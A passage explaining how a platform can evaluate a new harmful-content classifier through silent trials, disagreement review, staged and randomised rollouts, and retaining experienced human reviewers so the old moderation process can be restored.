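A company can learn more by running a new classifier beside the old one. The new classifier scores live posts, but the old one still makes every decision, so the new one's mistakes don't harm anyone. The posts come from the right platform and in the right languages, with harmful content at its real prevalence.

A silent trial also makes it much cheaper to compare the two. Reviewers only need to read the posts on which the classifiers disagree, because posts that both flag or both ignore don't affect the difference between them. Suppose this leaves 5,000 posts a day:

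| | Posts | Real threats | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old classifier flags | 3,000 | 90 | 2,910 |
| Only the new classifier flags | 2,000 | 60 | 1,940 |

The new classifier raises 970 fewer false alarms but finds 30 fewer threats. This difference might be chance on one day, but not if the results are similar for a week. The company has learned this without labelling a million posts a day. If it breaks the disagreements down by harm and language, it can also find a decline in threat detection that an average would hide.

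The comparison leaves out threats that both classifiers miss, so the company still needs random samples to estimate how many there are. It should also act on any real threat that only the new classifier flagged, even though the trial is supposed to be silent.

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the system either. Offenders have no reason to evade a classifier whose scores aren't acted on, and reviewers can't come to depend on scores they never see. To study those effects, a company has to put the system into use, preferably for a small share of users at first.

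A staged release limits the damage from common errors, which show up within days. It helps much less with rare ones. On a platform with 1,000 threats a day, a release to 1% of users would cover about ten a day, so the company would need a month to collect 300. If only ten of the 1,000 are threats that someone means to carry out, the release would cover about one every ten days, and collecting 300 would take more than eight years. A first month without problems therefore doesn't show that the system handles the gravest threats well.

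How the company chooses the first users matters too. If it starts with English speakers because the classifier works best in English, the results won't apply to speakers of other languages. If it chooses users at random within each language, it can compare them fairly with users who still have the old system, because a war or a change in the news affects both groups alike. Meta's public figures included no such comparison group after it raised its thresholds in 2025, so outsiders can't tell how much of the later rise in violent content came from the higher thresholds. Random assignment isn't perfect, because someone whose threats disappear can open a new account and land in the other group.

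A company can also give a new classifier control in stages. It might first let the classifier add posts to the review queue, then change their order, and only later remove posts or clear them without review. The last step needs the most caution for grave harms.

These measures protect users only if the company can return to the old process. It can restore an old classifier quickly, but the reviewers who worked with it are harder to replace. Harrison Dupré reported that one Meta employee described trying several times to raise a problem with other teams and finding that those teams no longer existed. A company should keep enough experienced reviewers to run the old process until the new one has handled a reasonable number of the rare cases, which may take years.
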